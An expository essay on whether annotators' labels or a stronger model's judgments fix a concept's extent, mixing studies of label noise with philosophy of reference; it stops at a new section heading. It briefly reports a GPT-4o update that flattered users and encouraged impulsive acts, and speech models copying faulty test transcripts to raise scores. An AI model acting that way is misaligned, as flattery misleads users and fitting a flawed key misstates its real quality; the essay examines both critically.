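# Whether human labels or a better model's judgments define the intended concept

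## What is in dispute when a model contradicts its annotators?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a category from examples that people have already sorted. These people are called annotators, and the category or answer they give an example is its label. Developers feed a model many labelled examples and adjust its internal parameters until its answers match the labels. They then test it on examples left out of training and compare its answers with another set of labels, the answer key. A score of 94% means the model's answers matched the key on 94 of every 100 examples.

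The intended concept is the category that the people who commission the labels want the model to learn. A concept's extension is the set of cases to which it correctly applies. Each label places one case inside or outside the extension, and it can be wrong. The possibility of error matters more as models improve, because a model that picks up features the annotators overlooked will contradict some labels. Someone then has to decide whether the label or the model's answer matches the concept. An extrapolation is a model's application of a concept to a case where the label is missing, doubtful or at odds with the model's answer.

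Machine-learning researchers often call the answer key "ground truth". Remote-sensing researchers have used the phrase since the 1960s for measurements taken directly at ground level, as opposed to readings of a distant image. In machine learning it often means only the labels a developer has chosen to treat as correct. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth results from a series of human choices. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset. Its compiler used a field guide to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and put those of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. The data no longer show which mushrooms those were. A model that called one of them edible would be marked wrong even if the mushroom was safe to eat.

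### Malignant moles and rude messages

How much trust a label deserves depends on the concept. Whether a mole is malignant depends on its cells, not on anyone's opinion, and doctors can often examine more than the photograph. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope, is an outside check, meaning evidence that depends on neither the annotators' nor the model's reading of the example. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions for training models. Pathology confirmed the diagnosis for more than half of the lesions. For the rest, the compilers accepted a long follow-up without change, microscopy of the living skin, or the independent agreement of two experts. They excluded cases with ambiguous pathology reports, such as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma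 in situ" (a nevus is an ordinary mole; melanoma in situ is a cancer that has not yet invaded deeper tissue), so the dataset's diagnoses are more clear-cut than those in a typical clinic.

Pathologists also differ over the tissue. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight expert pathologists independently review slides of 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. For 72 lesions (9.1%), no diagnosis got five votes, so the most experienced panelist chose the label. That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven, so another tie-breaker might well have chosen different labels. The experts agreed least on melanomas that had not yet become invasive, with unanimous diagnoses in only 10 of 73 cases.

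The label "rude message" can't be checked by examining tissue. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked 506 people to rate the politeness of 3,718 emails from one to five, with about seven ratings per email. Black participants tended to rate the same email as more polite than other racial groups did. In a parallel task, raters agreed only weakly on how offensive Reddit comments were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their averaged ratings still correlated at 0.67 with an older set of scores for the same comments, so the judgments were far from arbitrary. If a message is rude partly because people take it as rude, then their reactions are part of what the label is about. Philosophers call such a concept response-dependent, meaning that its correct use depends on how people do or would respond.

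### What a score against labels can show

A score against an answer key measures agreement with whoever made the key. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) states that its accuracy figures "represent the degree of agreement between the models' and the annotators' judgments". The human scores that developers compare models against also measure agreement. Annotators often look at the same input as the model, such as a photograph of a phone that may have a scratch. In such a task, as Andrew Ng's letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* points out, a "human-level performance" of 90% means only that a second annotator disagreed with the maker of the key on one example in ten.

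A model's score against a set of labels cannot show that the model is better than those labels. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, while a model that matches every label, including the wrong ones, will score 100%. A model can score above 95% only by repeating some of the mistakes.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open speech recognition models on public recordings, including European Parliament speeches whose official test transcripts contain many errors. For instance, a speaker says "Thank you Mr. President", but the transcript has only "Mr. President". The highest-scoring models often reproduced the faulty transcript word for word, which raised their scores. Some of them transcribed the same words correctly when the researchers cut the recording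 to a short stretch around them, so these models could recognize the words but had learned to depart from them.

The missing "thank you" is a systematic error, a mistake that annotators make regularly on a recognisable kind of case, and a model can learn to predict it. A model can't learn to predict random mistakes, because nothing in the example indicates when they will happen, so it can be more consistent than the people who trained it. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who had the same tendency to answer "yes" to any given example but answered partly by chance. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels. On new examples, the model matched the annotators better than they matched each other (0.67 against 0.58 on F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses). For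 example, if each annotator says "yes" to an example 80% of the time, they agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials, whereas a model that always says "yes" matches each of them in 80%. The simulation disproves the common belief that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on a model's score, but it doesn't show whether "yes" was the right answer.

To show that a model is better than people, one needs to know how often the people are right, but the true answers are usually unobserved. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) starts from this problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, relies mainly on simulations because with real data one usually does not know whether the model or the humans label better. The one exception is a set of small photographs with earlier labels, which the paper treats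 as correct. Measured against those labels, the average annotator was right 94% of the time and 9 of 45 combinations of model and prompt did at least as well, though errors in the earlier labels would make this comparison less reliable.

### Five sources of disagreement

When a model contradicts a label, the simplest explanation is that the annotator slipped. They understood the concept and had the evidence but still gave the wrong answer, through tiredness or a stray click. Slips are probably common in long, dull tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Not all of that inconsistency is carelessness, since a person who is unsure about a hard example will also answer differently on different days.

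Sometimes a careful annotator has missed evidence. A doctor may overlook a faint irregularity at the edge of a mole, or a reader may not know that a friendly-sounding phrase is an insult in the sender's dialect. Asking such an annotator again will produce the same label, but pointing out the missed feature will help. Many annotators may miss the same feature, which makes the error systematic.

In a borderline case, competent people who have all the evidence hesitate or disagree over whether the concept applies. Ng describes annotators who agree that a scratch under 1 mm on a phone does not count and that one over 3 mm does, but who label the scratches in between inconsistently. Ng's remedy is to have them agree on a threshold, say 1.5 mm, which makes the labels consistent and easier for a model to learn from. But the annotators set that threshold by agreement, not by examining the phones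 more closely.

Annotators may also be applying a different concept from the intended one. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and pairs of annotators agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The second group, which had only a short definition, did no better, at 72.5%. The third group applied detailed written guidelines on hate speech and agreed 93.7% of the time. The higher agreement shows that the detailed guidelines got people to apply one rule, but not that the rule correctly defines hatefulness. A model trained on the first group's labels and scored against the third group's would be marked wrong on some posts even if neither group had misread any.

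The model may also be wrong. For example, it may have learned to associate a doctor's ink marks beside a mole with cancer, and so call a harmless marked mole malignant. Such a model has in a sense learned a different concept too, but its answer counts as a model error because nobody intended that concept.

These causes call for different responses. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) consider labels for whether a chatbot's output is safe. They argue that failures to carry out the task call for training and quality control, vague rules call for rewriting, and differences in values call for deliberation about whose view to include. Majority voting, the usual practice, treats all three alike. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues concede that the boundaries blur, because clarifying a vague safety rule requires value choices. *VariErr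 NLI* (2024) states more bluntly that researchers have neither a theory nor a workable procedure for separating annotators' errors from legitimate variation.

### A thousand labels

An invented example shows how much the mix of causes matters. Annotators have labelled 1,000 photographs of moles as malignant or benign, and a model contradicts 60 of the labels. Reviewers with unlimited time and perfect information later sort the 60 disagreements by cause. The example assumes for now that the other 940 labels are correct.

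| Case | Number | Who is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and annotators agree | 940 | Both |
| Annotator's slip | 20 | Model |
| Evidence the annotator missed | 15 | Model |
| Borderline case | 15 | Open |
| Model error | 10 | Annotators |

The model scores 94% against the answer key, but its true accuracy is higher. It is right on 940 + 20 + 15 = 975 photographs, plus any borderline cases settled in its favor, so its accuracy is between 97.5% and 99%. The annotators are right on 940 + 10 = 950, plus the remaining borderline cases, so their accuracy is between 95% and 96.5%. The model is therefore ahead by one to four percentage points, although it is six points behind when scored against the key. The borderline cases affect only the size of the lead here, but if there had been more than 25 of them, the way they were settled would have determined who was ahead.

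Everyone in the example applied the same concept, malignancy. If the clinic had instead wanted to find moles that a surgeon should remove, which are not quite the same as malignant moles, the reviewers would also have had to reopen the 940 agreed cases.

The assumption that those 940 are all right is also generous. If annotators and model are both wrong on 30 of them, each loses three points of true accuracy, but the model's lead stays the same and a review of the 60 disputed cases will not reveal the errors. A model trained on labels from the same annotators has probably learned their systematic errors, so those errors are likely to be among the 940. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, which re-examined disputed answers and blamed annotators for 13 of GPT-4o's 31 apparent errors, warns that the number of mistakes among the answers on which the two agreed is unknown.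 In a few of the disputed cases, both were wrong and a third answer was right, which can happen whenever there are more than two categories.

### Two simple positions

One view is that the label defines the concept, so "rude" just means what suitably instructed annotators call rude, and a model that disagrees with them is wrong by definition. The opposing view is that a label is only evidence of the concept. On this view, whether a mole is malignant is a fact that an annotator reports more or less accurately, and better evidence can overturn the report.

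Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give statistical form to a closely related contrast. In their model of a single shared truth, the label that annotator *i* gives to example *j* on occasion *t* is

Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>,

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the true label, β<sub>j</sub> the error due to the difficulty of the example, ρ<sub>i</sub> the annotator's standing tendency to err and σ<sub>ijt</sub> the slip of the moment. Their alternative replaces μ<sub>j</sub> with μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, so that each annotator has a truth of their own, which differs from the shared interpretation by δ<sub>ij</sub>. This stops short of saying that every label is correct, because annotators can still fail to express their own view.

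The choice changes what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues applied both definitions to 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the others. When it meant a label that its own annotator rejected two months later, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. The ninefold figure needs some caution because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs partly from the pattern of labels, but the two definitions still gave opposite results.

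The evidence view seems clearly to fit "malignant mole", and the defining view "rude message", but neither fits perfectly. Eight pathologists disagreed over 72 lesions while looking at the slides, and someone who misreads an email can be wrong about its rudeness by their own standards. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that ordinary practice assumes a single truth and neglects genuine variation among people, which is a fair complaint about rudeness but a weaker one about tumours.

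The choice matters in practice because developers now use human judgments to train chatbots to be helpful and safe. Typically, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that over 30% of the examples in two collections of such preferences contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet the major public collections keep only one label per example.

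OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can go wrong when approval is used as a measure of helpfulness. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company suspected that several changes had together caused this and that the user ratings had probably made it worse.

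If users' approval defines "helpful", the update was an improvement and OpenAI was wrong to withdraw it. OpenAI treated approval as evidence of helpfulness and overruled it based on its staff's judgment and its written principles for model behaviour, which are also human judgments. A model that overruled its annotators would need a justification other than its own confidence. What could count as a justification depends on what makes it correct to apply a concept to a case.

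## What makes it correct to apply a concept to a case?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love every pious act and that every act the gods love is pious. They disagree about which fact explains the other. Euthyphro holds that an act is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates holds that the gods love it because it is pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* uses the dispute to introduce the work of the philosopher Crispin Wright, who calls it a question about the "order of determination".

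Human labels might define a concept or only provide evidence of it. Suppose a panel of annotators calls messages rude exactly when they are rude. Their verdicts might make the messages rude, or they might detect rudeness that was already there, and the labels would be the same either way. The difference matters when a model disagrees with the panel, because the model can correct the panel only if the verdicts detect rudeness rather than determine it.

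Philosophers have proposed that which cases a concept applies to is determined by the verdicts competent users actually give, by the nature of the thing those users are talking about, or by the verdicts they would give under ideal conditions.

### The verdicts people actually give

On the simplest view, "rude" covers whatever competent speakers call rude. This is plausible up to a point, since the word could hardly have got its meaning from anything but people's use of it. The view can allow for slips by counting only the verdict that most competent speakers give when they are paying attention. A vote among enough well-chosen annotators then samples the judgments that make an answer correct.

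Competent speakers may not share a single concept. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues used people's judgments of similarity and features to estimate how many variants of common concepts exist. They point out that many social and legal conflicts depend on differences in concepts. Racial groups differed in this way over the politeness of the emails in Pei and Jurgens's study, so the majority verdict on an email could depend on whom the researchers recruited.

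The view also leaves too little room for discovery. If "malignant" meant whatever doctors call malignant using current methods, a better test could never show that doctors had missed a cancer. It would only change what the word meant. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar objection about gold in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold available to the ancient Greek scientist Archimedes, but a modern chemist can tell it from gold. If "gold" means whatever passes the tests of the day, Archimedes would have been right to call the metal gold, the chemist is right to deny it, and the two do not disagree.

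Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call the metal gold. The metal might, for instance, have separated into two metals when it melted. If Archimedes had seen a few such experiments, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, even without understanding the theory behind them. Putnam concedes that this is a claim about what speakers intend, and that we can't be certain how ancient Greek words worked. Archimedes might have replied that the metal looked and weighed right, and that it needed nothing more to count as gold.

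It therefore matters whether annotators would withdraw a label after seeing more evidence. A doctor who calls a mole benign from a photograph will normally withdraw the label if a biopsy shows cancer. An annotator who labels a message "rude" may also withdraw the label after learning that its blunt phrase is an ordinary greeting in the sender's dialect. But the annotator may instead reply that the message was still rude to the person who read it, and that reply is not obviously a mistake.

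### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument is against two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. One is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension. If both are true, a word must have the same extension for any two people in the same psychological state.

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, and its inhabitants call it "water", but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth could share every belief and feeling about what they call "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word still covers H₂O and his double's covers XYZ. If someone had brought Oscar a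 glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and been mistaken. Everyone else on Earth would have made the same mistake, and Putnam estimates that scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference.

This raises the question of how people can talk about a substance whose nature none of them knows. In Putnam's account, a speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning roughly:

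x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" around here.

Two samples are the same liquid if they share the important physical properties, and scientists may take a long time to find out which properties those are. The speaker also assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what other speakers have called "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker will not want anyone to accept the definition.

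That presupposition limits how wrong everyone can be. A whole community can misjudge a particular sample, as Oscar's would with XYZ, or be wrong about what the thing is like. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recounts an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which an optical illusion has fooled everyone and the animals we take to be tigers turn out to have three legs and no stripes. Kripke thinks "tiger" would still refer to them. But a community could not easily be wrong about nearly all its samples at once, because those samples connect the word to the thing. Similarly, doctors' verdicts on clear cases should collectively help to establish what "malignant" refers to, even though any single verdict can be false. Putnam doesn't say how many could be false before the word stopped being connected to the thing.

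Most speakers can't check the samples themselves. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and said his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still covered only elms. He explained this by a "division of linguistic labor". People who wear gold rings rely on others who can test for gold, so the community has an ability that most of its members lack. Similarly, a lay annotator can't tell from a photograph whether a mole is malignant, but the annotator's word "malignant" still covers only malignant moles, and a pathologist can correct the annotator's use of it. The pathologist can be wrong too, because whether a mole is malignant doesn't depend on the pathologist's judgment.

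Externalism is the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Few would now say that people's beliefs about water alone determined what the word "water" applied to in 1750. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now," though that exaggerates the agreement.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979) argues in *Individualism and the mental* that other people's use of a word can also make a speaker wrong. In his example, a patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

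Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and pains, living the same life and hearing the same words in a community where doctors use and dictionaries define "arthritis" more broadly. There the word also covers other rheumatoid ailments, including the one the man believes he has in his thigh, so his use of it is correct. Burge concludes that in this second community the man has no beliefs about arthritis at all, since neither he nor the people around him use "arthritis" to mean arthritis. His thoughts are different even though everything inside him is the same, and only the social setting can account for the difference.

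The patient drops his claim to have arthritis in his thigh as soon as the doctor corrects him, which suggests that he meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it. This counts against the objection that he was never wrong because he was correctly applying a broader concept of his own.

If all the doctors and dictionaries applied "arthritis" to thighs, the word would have a wider meaning, so Burge's example does not show that everyone could be wrong. On Twin Earth, by contrast, the facts about the liquid can prove a whole community wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* credits Burge with adding social conventions to the things that determine the content of thoughts, and it is harder for a whole community to be wrong about its conventions than about chemistry.

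An annotator's instructions can work like the doctor's definition. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, an annotator who misremembered one of the detailed guidelines would be like Burge's patient. An annotator giving a personal reaction could have misread the post, but had no rule to misremember.

### Can the nature of a thing settle both cases?

Putnam's account seems to fit "malignant mole" well. A mole is malignant because of what its cells are and what they can do, so every doctor in a hospital may be wrong about one. But the things a term applies to may not always share a single nature. Putnam points out that "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but different chemistry. He adds that some diseases turned out to have no common hidden cause, only a cluster of symptoms.

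Which properties are important also depends on people's interests, as Putnam accepts. Doctors could classify a mole by how its cells look under a microscope, by the mutations they carry or by whether they would spread if the mole were not removed. These criteria usually give the same classification. When they don't, doctors have to decide which one matters, and they can't settle that by examining the cells more closely. Some of the expert pathologists' disagreement over early melanomas may be about which criterion matters.

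A rude message has no microscopic structure. Putnam's account allows for this, because if the samples of a kind have only superficial characteristics in common, those characteristics decide what belongs to it. He also thought that his account applied to most nouns, even "pencil". Perhaps rude messages share something less obvious than harsh words, such as disregard for the reader, expressed through conventions that the sender and the reader both know. If so, every annotator could be wrong about a message, for example because none of them knows that the sender and the reader are old friends who always insult each other. But it is much harder to see how the friends could both be wrong about their own conventions, because those consist of what the two of them do and accept.

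Different communities also have different conventions. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that another community's word "good" could have referred to a different property. Street finds no standard, independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes, for saying whose sense of the word is better. The argument is controversial for "good" but easier to accept for "rude", since few people think one country's table manners are the correct ones.

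Vayrynen argues that certain views about what fixes the reference of normative terms have moral implications. Similarly, when a company decides whose standards of rudeness its model should learn, it also decides whose feelings the model will protect, even if it describes the decision as clarifying a word.

### Verdicts under ideal conditions

People's responses might fix a concept's extension without every response counting. A tomato that looks grey at dusk is still red. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts like this one, and *Response-Dependence Theories* gives the basic idea: something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. In general terms,

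x is F if and only if, under conditions C, x tends to produce response R in subjects S.

*Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) considers the same scheme for moral wrongness, with disapproval as a simple choice of response. For "rude message", the response might be taking offence, the subjects might be fluent speakers who know the context, and the conditions might be a quiet room and enough time. An annotator's label is then a sample of the kind of response that determines whether a message is rude, though it may have been given under poor conditions. For example, the response of a tired annotator who has seen only one line of a long exchange does not count for much.

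Philip Pettit's version, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to Putnam's view. For Pettit, the concept of red picks out whichever property produces sensations of red in normal observers under normal conditions. That property may be a physical feature of surfaces. If so, a machine with better instruments could detect it more reliably than any one person, even though human responses determined which property the machine should look for.

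Wright goes back to the question that divided Socrates and Euthyphro. His formula is:

If conditions are optimal, then (x is F if and only if S judges that x is F).

The conditions come first in Wright's formula because creating them can change the thing being judged. A red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room may turn green when someone switches on the light to check its colour. The formula requires the chameleon's colour and the observer's judgment to match only once the light is on.

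People who think good judgments determine the extension can accept the formula, and so can people who think they merely track it. Wright sets four tests to decide between these views. Anyone who has the concept must be able to know by reflection alone that the formula is true. The description of the conditions must have real content and not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right". It must not presuppose facts about which things are F. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the judgments match the facts than that the judgments determine them. Pain fails this last test, because people are reliable about their own pains through feeling them directly, and judging that one is in pain does not create the pain.

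In Wright's view, colour passes all four tests. One can describe good viewing conditions, such as normal eyesight and the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day, without assuming what colour anything is. Shape fails because a person who judges by eye that a surface is square is wrong if measurement shows otherwise, and only experience shows that careful looking and careful measuring generally agree. Judgments of shape therefore track something that does not depend on them.

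Malignancy is like shape in this respect. Other evidence, such as the tumour later spreading, can overturn a pathologist's verdict, however good the slide and the microscope. Doctors had to learn from experience that trained pathologists are usually right. The verdict of a panel of ideal pathologists would be excellent evidence that a mole is malignant, but it would not make the mole malignant.

### Can anyone describe the ideal judge?

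Wright's own moral example is close to "rude message". He asks what it would take for someone's best judgment to settle whether a man's remark was "culpably insensitive". The judge must look into the man's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no errors of fact or logic, and pay full attention. A callous person could do all that and still get it wrong, so Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable. But whether someone is morally suitable is itself a moral question, so the conditions now presuppose the kind of fact that the judge's verdict was meant to determine. They also come close to guaranteeing the right answer by definition. Wright concludes that moral qualities are not like colours, although he does not think they are like shapes either.

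The American philosopher Roderick Firth had offered a description without this requirement in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them, including what everyone involved would experience. The observer has no personal stake or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act's moral status depends on how this observer would react to it. The description doesn't mention moral goodness, so it is not openly circular.

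The list still needs a justification. For example, it requires the ideal observer to be impartial, but some people would rather trust the judgment of a loyal friend. If the reason is that impartial people make better moral judgments, then the list still depends on a view about which judgments are better. Firth defended the list on the grounds that it comes from how people already approach moral questions, since they discount the opinion of someone who has a stake in the matter or does not know the facts. This makes the choice less arbitrary but ties the ideal to existing moral practice.

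A more modest solution may work for rudeness. A developer could choose judges who grew up speaking the dialect of the people concerned, know how those people are related and have read the whole exchange. These requirements can be stated without mentioning rudeness. They resemble Wright's conditions for colour, which call for statistically normal observers rather than perfect ones.

This works only as far as rudeness is a matter of convention. The philosopher Simon Blackburn notes that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would still be wrong, and everyone would just have become worse. But if everyone stopped minding when strangers used their first names, the natural conclusion would be that the habit was no longer rude. People use "rude" for both breaches of etiquette and contempt, and a panel of normal readers has much more authority over etiquette than over contempt.

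Changing conventions create a further problem. Peter Railton, another philosopher, defines red by how things look to normal humans "as they actually are", so grass would stay green even if something altered everyone's eyes to make it look red. Defining "rude" the same way would hold a model to the manners of the year when the annotators worked. Whoever commissions the labels has to say whether the intended concept should change as manners do.

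### When ideal judges disagree

Well-informed and attentive judges may still give different verdicts. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for theories that define value by the responses it tends to elicit in us, because we may not all respond alike. Two readers who know everything about a blunt email might judge it differently because one grew up in a family that argued loudly for fun and the other in a family that never raised its voice. More information about the email may not resolve their disagreement.

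One reply is that the concept is relative, so the message is rude to one kind of reader and not to another. Both readers are then right, but a developer who needs a single label still doesn't have one. Another reply is that whether a message is rude has a definite answer only where ideal judges would agree. Pettit and Frank Jackson accept something like this for response-dependent terms in general. They hold that if observers do not converge, there may be no property for the term to pick out.

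The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also relied on convergence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. Yudkowsky begins with a person who has to guess which of two boxes contains a diamond. The person chooses box A but, in an obvious sense, wants box B, because the diamond is in B. Humanity's extrapolated volition is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on these extrapolated wishes only where they agree.

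In the example of the boxes, a single missing fact separates what the person chooses from what the person wants. Most disagreements about values are less simple, and the result of extrapolation could depend on which arguments a person heard first. Yudkowsky called this unpredictability "spread". He also worried about "distance", the gap between an extrapolated wish and anything the present person would recognise as their own.

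The same worries apply to extrapolating from labels. It makes sense to ask what a doctor would have called a mole after seeing the biopsy, or what an annotator would have called a message after reading the rest of the exchange. But suppose that after months of reflection the annotator decides that taking offence is always pointless, and stops calling anything rude. The annotator may now understand rudeness better, or may just have lost interest in the concept. Appealing to what they would say if they thought longer does not distinguish the two.

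*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to get AI models to reveal what they know, suggests a more gradual approach. People could use the models' answers to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually their own near-future selves, who would then choose in turn. After many steps, the chosen people might be wise enough to judge questions that the first person could not even understand. Nobody has to describe the ideal judge in advance, because each step needs only the approval of an actual person. But different people could still end up with different judges. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the process could go wrong in many ways without those involved noticing.

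### Can AI systems become the experts?

If people can defer to experts about what their words apply to, they might one day defer to machines. Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that this would not be a radical step for followers of Putnam and Burge. As Cappelen and Dever read externalism, experts have the authority to determine the extension of certain terms. They also argue that AI systems' outputs can have meaning. If so, they see no reason why the experts who determine meanings have to be human.

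The word "determine" can mean two things, and the difference matters for disputed labels. An expert on gold can determine whether a ring is gold in the sense of finding out, and can be wrong about the metal. The doctors and lexicographers in Burge's example determine what "arthritis" covers in a stronger sense, since the word would cover something else if they all used it differently. A model that classified moles better than any doctor would be an expert in the first sense. People would be wise to consult it, but its answers could still be false.

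A model would be an authority in the stronger sense only if people treated its usage as the standard. Training it on their labels is not enough. Putnam describes a "structured cooperation" in which ordinary speakers rely on experts, and people could come to rely on AI in the same way. If millions of people asked a chatbot whether their drafts sounded rude and rewrote them until it no longer classified them as rude, their own judgments of rudeness might shift towards the chatbot's. The chatbot could then be right about which messages are rude, but only because people had come to follow its judgments.

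Cappelen and Dever also consider a more cautious view, on which people treat a model's output as evidence without asking what it means. For example, if a program reliably makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign, the blinking light is a good reason to believe that there is a stop sign, whether or not the light "means" anything.

Cappelen and Dever reply that it is unclear what justifies calling the program a stop sign detector. It responds to some complicated property of images that most of the stop signs in its training photographs had and most of the other objects lacked. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign, which would not confuse a person, can change the program's answer, so a stop sign can lack that property. Two networks trained on the same photographs can also learn different properties. Cappelen and Dever admit that their reply is not conclusive, and suspect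 that a full theory of when such a program is reliable would be close to a theory of what its outputs mean.

They are right that success on old photographs does not guarantee success on new ones, but that is an even better reason not to give a model authority over meaning. In one of their stories, a programmer trains a system to detect first loans that borrowers are likely to default on, then loans that would be costly to the bank, and finally whatever pattern improves the bank's finances. Profits rise, but nobody knows what pattern the program now detects. The bank might reasonably use the program to choose loans, but it would be odd to use it to define "risky borrower", because nobody could say what concept they were adopting.

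### Miasma at the party

Sometimes the people asking the question have a concept that rests on a false theory. Before germ theory, many doctors blamed disease on miasma, or foul air. The theory led to some sensible measures. Nursing Clio's *Miasma Theory* (2025) mentions better ventilation, public parks that served as "urban lungs" and respirators that filtered air through charcoal. By the end of the nineteenth century, germ theory was replacing miasma theory.

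Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, and people who think miasma does. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask whether there was miasma in the room. The AI could answer that there is no such thing as miasma. This is true if "miasma" has to mean a poisonous vapour, but the people might take the answer to mean that nothing at the party made the guests ill.

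Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that there was miasma. If miasma is these people's only explanation for why many guests fall ill together, then something real explains their judgments, and the AI should count that thing as miasma. In their second case, a bioterrorist gets the guest list and poisons everyone on it. People would again infer that there had been miasma, but the AI should say that there was none, because the poisoner has produced the same pattern only by coincidence.

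If people's actual verdicts determined what "miasma" applies to, the answer would be yes in both cases. Putnam's account gives the answers that Christiano and colleagues want, provided that "miasma" meant "whatever usually causes outbreaks like these". But people also believed that miasma was a vapour, so one could argue that their definition failed, just as someone would fail to define "water" by pointing at a glass of gin. Asking what they would say if they knew everything doesn't help much, because they would probably stop talking about miasma.

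Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, suggests that when the things people say about a phenomenon can't all be true, the interesting question is how much they can keep. Here they can keep the belief that something in the room made the guests ill and that fresh air would have helped, but they have to give up the belief that the cause was a foul vapour. It seems reasonable to keep a good part of the concept because it served people well in practice. Oseroff (2017), in *A Problem for Epistemic Counter-Closure*, argues that miasma theory, though false, made very reliable predictions in several areas of public health.

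A bare "yes" could still do harm, because people who heard it might clear away the rubbish outside and invite the same infected guests back the next evening. A better answer would be that what they call miasma was present, but that it is odourless and passes from person to person. Christiano and colleagues do not require this explanation, because they are concerned with questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows the facts. For the same reason, they would not treat a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure of a training method. They write that the human concept is too poor to yield clear answers, and that saying what the AI ought to do is a problem for philosophy.

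In some cases, the concept of miasma does seem to leave open whether it applies, as with a stinking cellar where nobody has ever caught anything and a sweet-smelling ballroom where one guest has flu. The miasma is in the ballroom if the word refers to what causes outbreaks, but in the cellar if it refers to foul air. Most believers in miasma would have looked for it in the cellar. But as long as they thought that foul air caused the outbreaks, they had no reason to choose between the two meanings, so their past use of the word may not determine which one is correct.

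## Do past labels settle borderline cases?

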